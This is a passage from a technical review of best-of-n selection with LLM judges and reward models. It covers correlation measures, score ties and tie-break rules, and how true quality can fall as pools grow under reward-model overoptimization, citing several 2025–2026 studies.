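| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
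| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Every judge's overall correlation was higher than its within-prompt correlation. Much as the jointly normal model predicts, recovery stayed within about 6 percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. Using that correlation as an estimate of recovery fits the results better than Landesberg's planning thresholds, under which a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 but reached only 21.0% recovery.

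The rule can also fail badly. In another test, which used GPT-5.2's labels as the reference, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but recovered only 2% of the possible gain. It is therefore safer to measure recovery directly than to infer it from a correlation.

Mathematics provides a useful check because the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. Landesberg used 512 problems with 32 answers each, all labelled right or wrong. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in the labels, compared with 81% for the Arena prompts, so they could inflate the overall correlation less. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%.

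The candidates in the Arena pools came from two models and two sets of instructions, whereas in ordinary best-of-n selection a developer usually samples one model repeatedly under the same instructions. A judge that prefers one model's style could do well or badly on the Arena pools for reasons that wouldn't matter among samples from a single model.

Landesberg ran a small pilot of the ordinary arrangement. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but only 0.29 within prompts. Top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, and recovery was 2.2%. Selection appears to have been nearly useless, though with only 24 prompts, chance alone could easily move recovery by 10 points or more. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how much selection would gain, but better evidence that a high overall correlation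 can mislead in ordinary use.

### Doubts about the reference labels

Landesberg took the stored quality scores as given, and one passage in his appendix implies that they came from people. But they probably came from the earlier work with Narayan, which used 4,961 Arena prompts and five systems, including an unhelpful one, with labels supplied by GPT-5. If Landesberg reused those labels, his main results measure agreement with GPT-5 and can't show whether people would prefer the selected answers.

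GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation. It is closely related to GPT-5, probably shares many of its preferences, and matched the labels far better than any other judge. But the explanation makes the main test's result hard to understand. The judge in that test was the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg and Narayan used for their labels, and two readings by the same model should correlate much more strongly than 0.47.

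The stricter test of pairwise judging has a similar problem. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% of the possible gain in that test, compared with 21.0% in the main test. Even with only 40 prompts, that difference is too large to be due to chance, and Landesberg doesn't explain it. The main scores may have come from a weaker judge than the one he names, or the two tests may have used different labels.

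The GPT-5 figures are therefore doubtful, and they especially need independent replication because the study has a single author. The general warning about overall correlation is better supported, because it follows from the arithmetic of prompt averages and deviations and held for all five other judges and for the mathematics problems.

### Choosing one research run from several

*Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) tested selection on runs by research agents, which search for information and write long reports. To make each pair of runs, the researchers checked that an original run lacked a particular flaw, then had a language model insert that flaw in one place in a copy. The flaw might be invented evidence, a citation attached to the wrong claim, or a search that missed part of the question. Two annotators then checked each pair.

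Judges scored each run separately and succeeded on a pair if they gave the verified run a higher score than the flawed one. The best overall results were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than guessing. Small flaws in long runs can easily leave a coarse score unchanged.

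Judges found the flaws more often when they read a run only as far as the relevant step and rated only that step. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. But the benchmark's designers knew which step to ask about, while a developer choosing among real runs would have to check every step.

In the selection test, the verified run had to score higher than all of its four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy fell more for flaws in the agent's working process than for flaws in final reports. *Time to REFLECT* concludes that judges' scores are less reliable for best-of-n selection than for isolated pairs, and it points to the difficulty of comparing several long runs.

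But the judge in this test scores each run separately rather than comparing them, and the highest score wins. Adding more rivals makes success harder even if none of the scores change, because a run must outscore its strongest rival to win. The fall in accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the judge became less skilled when it faced more candidates.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how far accuracy could fall as the number of flawed versions grows. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, errors are independent, and the verified run outscores any one flawed version 75% of the time, it would have the top score about 48% of the time against four flawed versions and about 37% of the time against seven. A judge choosing at random would pick the verified run 50% of the time against one flawed version, 20% against four, and 12.5% against seven.

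The fall from pairwise accuracy to selection accuracy also depends on how the judge's mistakes are spread across groups. Suppose each group contains a verified run and four flawed versions of it, and the judge gets 75% of pairs right. If it misses one flawed version in every group, its selection accuracy is zero. If it misses all four in a quarter of the groups and none in the rest, its selection accuracy is 75%. A judge that never detects invented evidence would fail in every group that contains it. Such differences may be why the fall was larger for the working process than for final reports.

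Testing for a real loss of skill would require having a judge read all the runs together. If the judge picked the verified run less often this way than by scoring each run separately, the longer reading task would be a plausible cause.

Selection accuracy is also a poor measure of how bad a wrong choice is. One of the benchmark's flaws is a grammatical error, "admit" in place of "admits", and another attributes a result to the wrong chemical compound. Choosing either flawed version counts as the same failure. Recovery would distinguish them only if someone first labelled how much worse each flaw makes the run.

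## Ties at the top of the scale

When several candidates share the top score, the final choice depends on something other than the score. This happened on 99% of the Arena prompts that Landesberg tested. Ties limit selection most at the maximum of the scale, because a better candidate can't score any higher. Enlarging the pool then adds more tied candidates without producing a clearer winner.

### How a ceiling limits the gain

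Suppose a judge would give full marks to a share p of the outputs that a model writes for some prompt. In a pool of n independent candidates, the probability that at least one gets full marks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the average number with full marks is np. If p is 0.3, a pool of 8 has at least one such candidate 94% of the time and 2.4 on average. With 16 candidates, the probability is over 99% and the average is 4.8. A tie needs at least two, which happens 74% of the time with 8 candidates and 97% of the time with 16.

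If the developer then picks at random among the tied candidates, the winner's expected quality is the average quality of all outputs that get full marks. Adding candidates makes the pool more likely to contain one of these outputs but doesn't raise their average, so expected quality levels off.

In the jointly normal model, this happens early. Suppose the judge's scores would follow a bell curve on an unlimited scale, but the actual scale gives full marks to the top 30% of outputs. Those outputs would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the unlimited scale, about the same as the best of five candidates. So even an enormous pool does only about as well as five candidates would without the ceiling. Doubling the pool from 8 to 16 adds only about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 on the unlimited scale. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, this ceiling would cut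 the winner's true gain from 1.02 points to 0.67.

The formula requires the value of p for a single prompt, and using an average over many prompts can mislead. If p is 0.6 on half the prompts and zero on the other half, the average is 0.3, but only about half of all pools of 8 will contain a candidate with full marks.

A ceiling also makes the logged scores look better than they should. With p at 0.3, 30% of random outputs get full marks, but 94% of the winners from pools of 8 do. The winners with full marks are no better on average than random outputs with full marks.

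### The tie-break as a second selector

Software has to return one candidate, so some rule settles a tie, even if nobody chose the rule. Python's built-in `max` function, for example, returns the first of several equal items. This is as good as a random choice if the candidates are independent samples from one model, listed in the order the model wrote them. If they come from several models in a fixed order, the rule favours whichever model comes first.

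Breaking ties by choosing the shortest candidate strongly favors brevity. If lengths follow a bell curve, the shortest of five tied candidates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean length. This could improve or harm the output, depending on whether short answers are better for the task. Either way, researchers might attribute the result to the judge when it came from the tie-break.

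Two developers with the same candidates and scores can select different outputs if they break ties differently. When ties are common, a description of a selector is incomplete without its tie-break rule.

### How judges use their scales

Some judges give mostly high scores even when many candidates are wrong. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by language models, and five of the nine were wrong. The instructions reserved 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions. The two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions scores near 10, while the two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across the scale.

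Both Qwen3 judges scored 53% of the wrong solutions above the average for their problem. This can happen when most scores are near the maximum and a few low ones pull the average down, so that even a wrong solution with a typical score is above average.

The range of the scale affects the scores too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions and then grade its own answers on thirteen scales. They kept the rest of the instructions the same and converted every score to a 0–100 scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the answers graded on a 0–5 scale averaged 97.4 after conversion. If the judge gave only whole numbers, at least 87% of these answers must have received full marks, because a 4 converts to 80.

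The Arena-Hard average was 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales, 98.0 on a scale from −5 to 2, and 88.3 on one from 0.3 to 0.7. A lower average doesn't necessarily mean the judge separated the answers better. The table shows the most common score across all 2,284 answers for several ranges, including some from a follow-up experiment.

| Range | Most common score | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
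| 0 to 5 | 5 (the maximum) | 78.9% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 (the maximum) | 77.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% |
| 0.74 to 8.74 | 8.74 (the maximum) | 25.6% |

With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, the judge still tended to give the round number 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. The average score fell, but more than half the answers got the same score. The unusual range of 0.74 to 8.74 reduced crowding at the top, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the extra spread reflected real differences between answers to the same prompt.

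Their results show that a crowded scale can still be used to compare whole systems. They graded answers from eight models on six of the scales, and the ranking of the models was the same on every scale for both Arena-Hard and a mathematics benchmark. A model's average can reflect how often its answers get full marks, but that doesn't help anyone choose between two candidate answers that both got full marks.

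### Selecting among eight versions of a table

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), by another researcher named Kim, measured how ties affect selection. The task was to convert a picture of a table into HTML, the code that web pages are written in. The reference label was TEDS, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the output's structure and cell contents match a known correct version. The FinTabNet dataset supplied 476 tables from the annual reports of large US companies, and OmniDocBench supplied 272 from documents such as academic papers, textbooks and newspapers.

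Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version of each table. The same model then acted as the judge, comparing the code with the picture, listing errors and giving a score from 0 to 100. It used that feedback to revise the table. Seven rounds of revision gave eight versions of each table, and Kim checked which one the judge's scores would select. These candidates are successive revisions rather than the independent samples used in ordinary best-of-n selection.

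About 80% of the judge's scores were 95 or higher. On FinTabNet, 90% of tables had a tie for first place, and on average 5.3 of the eight versions shared the top score. Some of these ties were harmless because the versions were identical. But when two versions differed, the judge still gave them equal scores 49.1% of the time on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even when their TEDS scores were at least 0.05 apart, it tied them 42.2% of the time on FinTabNet and 23.6% on OmniDocBench.

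Kim measured recovery against the first version, so zero means doing no better than keeping that version. The table also shows the results relative to a random pick, which is the more usual baseline.

| Version kept | FinTabNet, against first version | FinTabNet, against random pick | OmniDocBench, against first version | OmniDocBench, against random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0% | 43% | 0% | −11% |
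| Top score, earliest if tied | −33.2% | 25% | 27.7% | 19% |
| Top score, latest if tied | −96.4% | −11% | 20.2% | 11% |
| Top score, random if tied | −74.4% | 1% | 21.5% | 13% |
| Random version | −76.8% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Always the last | −107.9% | −18% | 7.8% | −2% |

On FinTabNet, choosing by the judge's scores and breaking ties at random did hardly better than ignoring the scores. Taking the earliest tied version helped because revision tended to make these tables worse. Average TEDS fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. Always keeping the first version, without a judge, beat all three tie-break rules.

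The earliest-version rule, measured against a random pick, recovered about as much as Landesberg's GPT-5 judge did on Arena prompts (21%). But the tie-break can account for most of that figure on FinTabNet. Kim also simulated scores with the same pattern of ties but no information, and couldn't statistically distinguish the judge's scores from them on this dataset.

The judge did somewhat better on OmniDocBench, where revision left average quality almost unchanged. It recovered 13% of the possible gain over a random pick with random tie-breaking, though the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above zero.

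### Scoring the same tables with other judges

If ties were the whole problem, a judge that rarely tied should have selected better versions. Kim tested this on FinTabNet by having other judges score the stored versions, and also tried Gemini with stricter instructions. The tie rates below are for pairs of versions that differ. The agreement column shows how often the judge preferred the version with the higher TEDS when it scored the two differently. The last three columns show recovery against the first version under each tie-break rule.

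| Judge | Tables | Tied pairs | Agreement with TEDS | Earliest | Latest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 476 | 49.1% | 61.5% | −33.2% | −96.4% | −74.4% |
| Same, stricter instructions | 476 | 50.4% | 65.1% | −16.2% | −89.2% | −68.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 143 | 6.4% | 54.8% | −30.7% | −33.5% | −31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 12.7% | 45.9% | −43.4% | −35.1% | −41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75 | 32.9% | 57.9% | −19.6% | −22.8% | −23.9% |

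The choice of tie-break rule changed the original judge's recovery by 63 percentage points, but changed GPT-5.4-nano's, which seldom had ties, by less than 3. Still, none of the three judges GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did detectably better than a random pick. When they scored versions differently, their preferences agreed with TEDS only about half the time.

One reason is that the judges and the reference tables follow different conventions. FinTabNet often puts a section label in an ordinary cell in the first column. In one example, the judge flagged this as obscuring the table's hierarchy, so Gemini turned the label into a header across the full width of the table, and TEDS fell. Kim examined 48 of the judge's criticisms of first versions. A language model classified 28 of them as inconsistent with the reference tables, and Kim classified 34 that way. There was no human evaluation,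 so readers might have preferred some of the versions that scored lower on TEDS.

Using revisions as candidates may also have made selection harder. Each revision addresses the same judge's complaints about the previous version, so later versions may suit that judge's preferences without being more accurate. To check this, Kim generated eight independent versions of each of 40 tables. Selection still did not beat a random pick by a statistically detectable margin, whichever tie-break rule was used. But the test is too small to rule out a useful selector, since with random tie-breaking the interval for recovery against a random pick ran from roughly −19% to 39%.

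Selection did work in one of Kim's other tests, on 100 tables per model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the tables, the first versions averaged only 0.57 on TEDS, and the best version of each table averaged 0.13 higher. The judge still gave many tied scores, but its choices beat a random pick under all three tie-break rules. A coarse score can be enough when candidates differ a lot, but it is least useful when a strong model produces candidates of similar quality.

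### Finer scales and harder criteria

The simplest remedy is a scale with more possible scores, but a judge may not use them. Kim's original judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only 12 different scores on FinTabNet. GPT-5.4-nano used 47 and still chose poorly. If the extra distinctions are arbitrary, the selector still chooses more or less at random among outputs that would have tied on a coarser scale, but the log no longer records a tie.

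Stricter instructions don't reliably help either. In a stricter version, Kim warned the judge that earlier scores had been too high and told it to use the full range and count anything uncertain as incorrect, but the share of scores at 95 or above rose from 80% to 89%.

Instructions that make average scores easier to compare between scales can also increase ties, which give a selector less basis for choosing between answers. Kim and colleagues told the judge to reserve the maximum for a fully correct, perfect answer. This brought scores on unusual ranges closer to those on the 0–5 scale, partly by making the judge use the maximum more often. On a set of mathematics problems graded from 6.2 to 7.2, 95.4% of answers got full marks, compared with 72.4% when the instructions only listed the permitted scores.

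Changing what the judge checks is more promising in principle. Suppose a rubric has four criteria and each candidate has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. About 66% of candidates will get full marks, compared with about 6% if the chance is 50%. Criteria that nearly every candidate meets do little to separate them, so a developer can replace them with criteria that some otherwise good candidates fail.

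Harder criteria help only if they matter to the user and the judge assesses them correctly. Scoring candidates on punctuation, for example, could break every tie without improving the choice. Where a program can check a criterion, it avoids the judge's errors. For tables, Kim suggests using fixed rules to detect changes in merged cells or the number of rows, which the judge often missed.

### Repeated readings and token probabilities

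Averaging several readings can break a tie if the judge's score varies from one reading to the next. Suppose one solution gets 10 out of 10 on 90% of readings and another on 60%. A single reading of each will often give both a 10. Over eight readings, the first has a 43% chance of averaging 10, while the second has less than a 2% chance.

Averaging many yes-or-no verdicts from a judge can produce a fine scale. Son and colleagues scored each solution 64 times with the two GPT-OSS judges, using three sets of instructions. The judges gave a score from 1 to 10 under the first set, a score from 0 to 7 under the second, and only a verdict on whether the solution was correct under the third. The rankings from the averaged scores were very similar, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Sixty-four yes-or-no verdicts can give 65 different averages, so the coarse scale did little harm.

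They reported no such comparison for the Qwen3 judges, whose scores crowded near 10, but they did measure how well all four judges ranked the solutions after averaging 64 scores. The larger Qwen3 judge and the smaller GPT-OSS judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one about equally often (69.5% and 69.0% of the time, counting ties as half). However, the Qwen3 judge's top-ranked solution was correct for only 62.6% of problems, compared with 72.1% for the GPT-OSS judge. A ceiling on scores would cause this pattern, because it makes the best solutions hard to separate while leaving clearly bad ones easy to identify. With 70 original problems and their variants, chance could account for some of the difference.

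Son and colleagues also found that the average of eight readings was usually within 5% of the scale's range of the 64-reading average. On a 10-point scale that is half a point, which can still change which of two close candidates scores higher. Repeated readings also take a lot of computation. Their larger Qwen3 judge generated about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reading, so 64 readings of one solution took nearly 780,000.

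Averaging several scores for each answer still leaves most good candidates tied if almost every score is full marks. Even when averaging breaks ties, the choices may improve only slightly, as in Landesberg's test with five scores per answer.

A method that takes less computation estimates the average of many readings from a single one. It weights each possible score by the probability that the language model judge calculates for it before writing a score. If the judge puts a 90% probability on 10 and 10% on 9, the weighted score is 9.9. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, it is 9.6. Two candidates with these probabilities would tie if each received the judge's most likely score, which is 10 in both cases, but the weighted scores can separate them.

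The method requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also works less well when the judge writes a critique first, because the critique may settle the score and leave nearly all the probability on one number. Separate readings can produce different critiques, which a single set of probabilities doesn't capture. Neither Kim nor Son and colleagues tested this method, so their results don't show how much it would improve selection.

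### Comparing candidates directly

A judge that gives two candidates the same score may still prefer one when it sees them together. Direct comparison worked well in Landesberg's test with pairs of answers. Kim also tried it on the table versions, running a seven-match knockout tournament for each table and judging each match in both orders.

The judge didn't help on FinTabNet, where recovery against the first version was −103%, significantly worse than a random pick. On OmniDocBench, recovery was 23%, compared with 10% for a random pick, but this was no clear improvement over separate scores. When the two versions differed, the judge chose the one with the higher TEDS 48.4% of the time on FinTabNet and 49.1% on OmniDocBench. It also changed its choice in about a quarter or more of those matches when Kim reversed the order.

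Another weak result comes from *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025), which tested Gemini on 246 articles from three leading information-systems journals. All the articles had passed peer review, much as the top candidates in a pool may all be good. Gemini's grades distinguished poorly between the articles, and the paper described ranking by pairwise comparison as "faintly scalable".

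To find out whether the scale or the judge is the problem, a developer can take pairs of answers that tied on score but have different reference labels, and ask the judge to compare each pair in both orders. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge usually chose the better answer in such pairs. Direct comparison, or perhaps a better scale, can make use of that ability.

A result near 50%, like the one for Kim's tables, means the judge has no useful preference under that reference label. It may detect no difference, or it may detect differences unrelated to the label. Better scoring of the same preferences won't fix either problem. The developer needs a different judge, criteria that focus on what matters, or a check that doesn't rely on a language model.

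When scores differ only slightly, keeping a trusted default can be safer than choosing the highest-scoring output. Kim simulated a rule that kept the first version of a table unless a later one scored at least 20 points higher. On OmniDocBench, this rule replaced 27 of 272 first versions and recovered 44.5% of the possible improvement over them. On FinTabNet, it replaced 12 of 476 and recovery was −10.8%, which was not clearly different from keeping every first version. Kim chose the 20-point margin after seeing the results, so the OmniDocBench figure may be too high. When candidates are sampled independently, the first is a random pick, so a large margin would give up much of the benefit of selection.

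If the developer has no way to choose among candidates with full marks, they can generate candidates one at a time and stop at the first that gets full marks. If the probability p that a candidate gets full marks is 0.3, this takes 3.3 candidates on average. The expected quality is the same as when choosing at random among the tied winners in a pool of 16.

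## What happens to true quality as the number of candidates grows

As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its true quality may rise, level off or fall. It levels off, for example, when many candidates tie at the top of the scale. The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured a fall, and later work has tried to explain when this happens and how to prevent it.

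### A proxy model selects and a gold model re-scores

Measuring true quality for pools of many sizes takes so many judgments that paying people for them would have been expensive. The OpenAI researchers instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. A proxy selected the best of n answers, and the gold model scored that answer.

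The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. This curve fitted the gold scores:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is how much higher the gold model scores the selected answer than a random one, on average, and d measures how strongly selection changes the output. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. R peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is α/β.

The researchers calculated d as the square root of

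log n − (n − 1)/n

They took this expression to be the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the winners and ordinary outputs, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Because it grows slowly, the gold score falls gradually after its peak. If the gold score peaked at 100 candidates, the curve would give 92% of the peak gain at either 16 or 1,000 candidates, and 56% at 60,000.

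The curve, chosen using pools of up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the gold scores for pools of up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data selected better answers. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, a proxy did barely better than chance. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the expression for the divergence is an upper bound. Suppose a model gives one of two answers, each half the time, and the selector always prefers the first. With 16 candidates, the first answer wins almost every time, and the true divergence is about 0.69, while the expression gives 1.8. The gap matters most when a model often gives the same answer. The OpenAI curve still describes how the gold score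 changes with n, because the researchers fitted it using the same expression.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the winner beats a fresh random output at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The limit is 94% for 16 candidates and 99% for 100, so by this measure even a perfect selector gains little beyond a few dozen candidates.

The gold-model experiment has two limits. It measures how closely a proxy matches another reward model, which may differ from human judgment. Also, α and β are fitted to gold scores, so the curve doesn't explain why one selector's chosen outputs get worse as n grows and another's don't.

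### Why a large pool tests only the top ranks

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain the fall using the selector's ranking. Imagine listing everything the model might write for a prompt in order of the selector's score. An output at rank u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at rank u. The winner's expected true quality is then

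V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

The term n u^(n−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank. It is the derivative of u^n, the probability that all n candidates lie at or below rank u. With one candidate, every rank is equally likely, but with 64, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time.

In an invented example, a selector ranks a model's answers to mathematics problems. Answers in the lower half of the ranking are correct 40% of the time. Those in the upper half are correct 70% of the time, except for the top 1%, which look impressive but are correct only 20% of the time. The last column shows a selector without this flaw, whose top 1% is also correct 70% of the time.

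| Candidates | Winner comes from the top 1% | Winner is correct | Winner is correct, without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 15% | 62.6% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 47% | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 92% | 23.8% | 70.0% |

The flawed selector does best with 5 candidates, and with 64 it does worse than a random pick. But the two selectors differ on only 1 answer in 100, so their overall accuracy and within-prompt correlation would be almost the same, and it would be hard to detect the flaw from either measure.

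An additional candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best, so the benefit of going from 32 candidates to 33 depends mainly on whether true quality, Q, rises or falls with score rank around the 97th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's expected quality, V(n), can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same, and a developer can safely stop at the first n where another candidate no longer helps.

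A flaw found only in the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs would affect at most 3% of winners from pools of 32, but up to 63% of winners from pools of 1,000. A test on small pools therefore can't show that large ones are safe.

The formula uses only ranks, so rescaling a reward model's scores doesn't affect it. The jointly normal model is a special case in which Q keeps rising through the highest ranks.

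### How different scoring errors affect large pools

Gui and colleagues also work out which kinds of error make Q fall. They treat a score as true quality plus an error and assume quality has a minimum and a maximum. The effect on Q in a large pool depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with a quality of 1, and the other half are wrong, with a quality of 0. An answer that scores 4 is either a correct answer overrated by 3 points or a wrong one overrated by 4. If an error of 4 is much rarer than an error of 3, the answer is probably correct. If the two errors are about equally common, the score is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct.

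The table shows the results of this reasoning for four kinds of error. Each entry is the chance that an answer with the given score is correct. In each of the first three kinds, the error has the same distribution for correct and wrong answers. In the fourth, the standard deviation of the error is 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones.

| Score | Gaussian (standard deviation 1) | Laplace (scale 1) | Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | Gaussian, wider for wrong answers |
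|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |

*Gaussian* errors follow a bell curve, where each extra point of error cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. A higher score is therefore always better evidence of quality, and the winner's quality keeps rising slowly toward the maximum. If quality varies continuously, going from a thousand candidates to a million would close only about 30% of the remaining gap.

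If the score's errors follow a Laplace distribution, they become rarer by the same factor with every extra point. Above a score of 1, a higher score adds no information about quality, so the winner's quality levels off as the number of candidates grows. In this example it levels off at 73%, which is still better than a random pick.

With *heavy-tailed* errors, such as those that follow Student's t distribution, very large errors are rare but not much rarer than slightly smaller ones. The highest scores then come mostly from luck. The winner's expected quality peaks at 11 candidates and eventually returns to the average, 50% in this example. Gui and colleagues calculate that the peak would be at 5 candidates with 1 degree of freedom, where the tail is heavier, and at 22 to 24 candidates with 5 degrees of freedom. Even if only a small share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian,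 expected quality eventually returns to the average, though perhaps only in pools too large to be practical.

If errors vary most on bad outputs, selection can end up worse than a random pick even when the errors are Gaussian. Wrong answers then have the widest range of scores, so they get both the lowest and the highest. This might happen with a judge that scores good answers consistently but sometimes greatly overrates a fluent wrong one. The judge doesn't have to prefer bad outputs on average, unlike the judge in the earlier example that favours confident answers.

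These results describe scores with no upper limit, like those reward models produce. An LLM judge that scores out of 100 cannot go higher, so its largest overestimates cluster at 100.

Simulations with pools of up to 512 candidates matched the theory. True quality never fell with Gaussian or Laplace errors, but it always did with the four heaviest-tailed distributions. A stronger correlation between score and quality delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tail, the peak moved from 12 candidates to 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.95.

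When a selector's errors varied most on bad outputs, it could rank outputs well overall and still choose worse ones as the pool grew. One selector ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, yet the true quality of its winners peaked at 32 candidates and was 0.6 standard deviations lower at 512. In the worst case, the winners from pools of 512 were worse than random picks.

### How often quality falls in real candidate pools

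Gui and colleagues tested whether this happens with real reward models. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the same answers. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as they normally would, none showed a statistically clear fall in true quality on either set.

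The researchers then withheld the question and gave the reward models only the answer. With one of them, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on MATH-500 now peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 6.0 percentage points between 4 and 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct less often than the average answer.

The missing question alone doesn't explain this. In another test, the researchers kept the normal chat format but replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. Accuracy peaked at 96 candidates and then fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Pairing each answer with the wrong question caused no clear fall either. In the version that failed, the answer appeared where the user's message normally goes. This unfamiliar format probably contributed to the failure, so the case is better evidence about using a reward model incorrectly than about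 ordinary selection.

The largest test used a public dataset, PPE, with 32 answers to each prompt. Four models wrote the answers, and the tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. Thirteen reward models scored answers on all five tasks, and in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all on the programming task.

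Even among these six reward models, accuracy clearly rose and then fell with only one, Eurus-RM-7B, where it peaked at 2 candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With four others, accuracy was highest without selection, and choosing the best of 32 lowered it by 4.5 to 17.1 points. Those four ranked a wrong program above a correct one more often than not, so they were bad selectors for this task.

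Overall ranking accuracy and the quality of the top-ranked answers were about equally good at predicting where a smaller pool would help. An ordinary accuracy check would therefore have caught most of the problems. In theory, a selector can rank well overall and still misjudge the top answers, but this dataset contains no clear example.

The same reward model could be useful or harmful depending on which model wrote the programs. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were 13.0 points more likely than average to be correct when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 12.7 points less likely when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them.

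Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy also fell on tasks outside programming. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, and the researchers chose among them mainly with a reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%.

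Larger pools can't fully explain the different findings. In this study, accuracy on GSM8K also fell with two other reward models. One of them, a Skywork model with about a billion parameters, was among the four that Gui and colleagues tested on the same problems. In their test, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points between 12 and 256 candidates, a drop that could be due to chance. They used a different model to write the answers, which again suggests that the result depends on the combination of writer and selector.

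The required answer format may also have played a part. Much of BIG-Bench Hard is multiple choice, where blind guessing should do much better than 1.7%, so many of the winners were probably marked wrong for not stating the answer in the required form. One high-scoring answer in the study was long, wrong and in the wrong format. Preferring such answers is still a failure of selection, but a program that discarded badly formatted answers first might prevent much of it.

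### Selecting robot actions with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced scoring errors when selecting actions for a simulated robot arm. A model used camera images and a written instruction to propose up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted each sequence's outcome and scored it for safety and progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, then the process repeated.

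The researchers tried the selector's simulator without faults and with each of three faults: objects misplaced at random by around 10 cm, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly.

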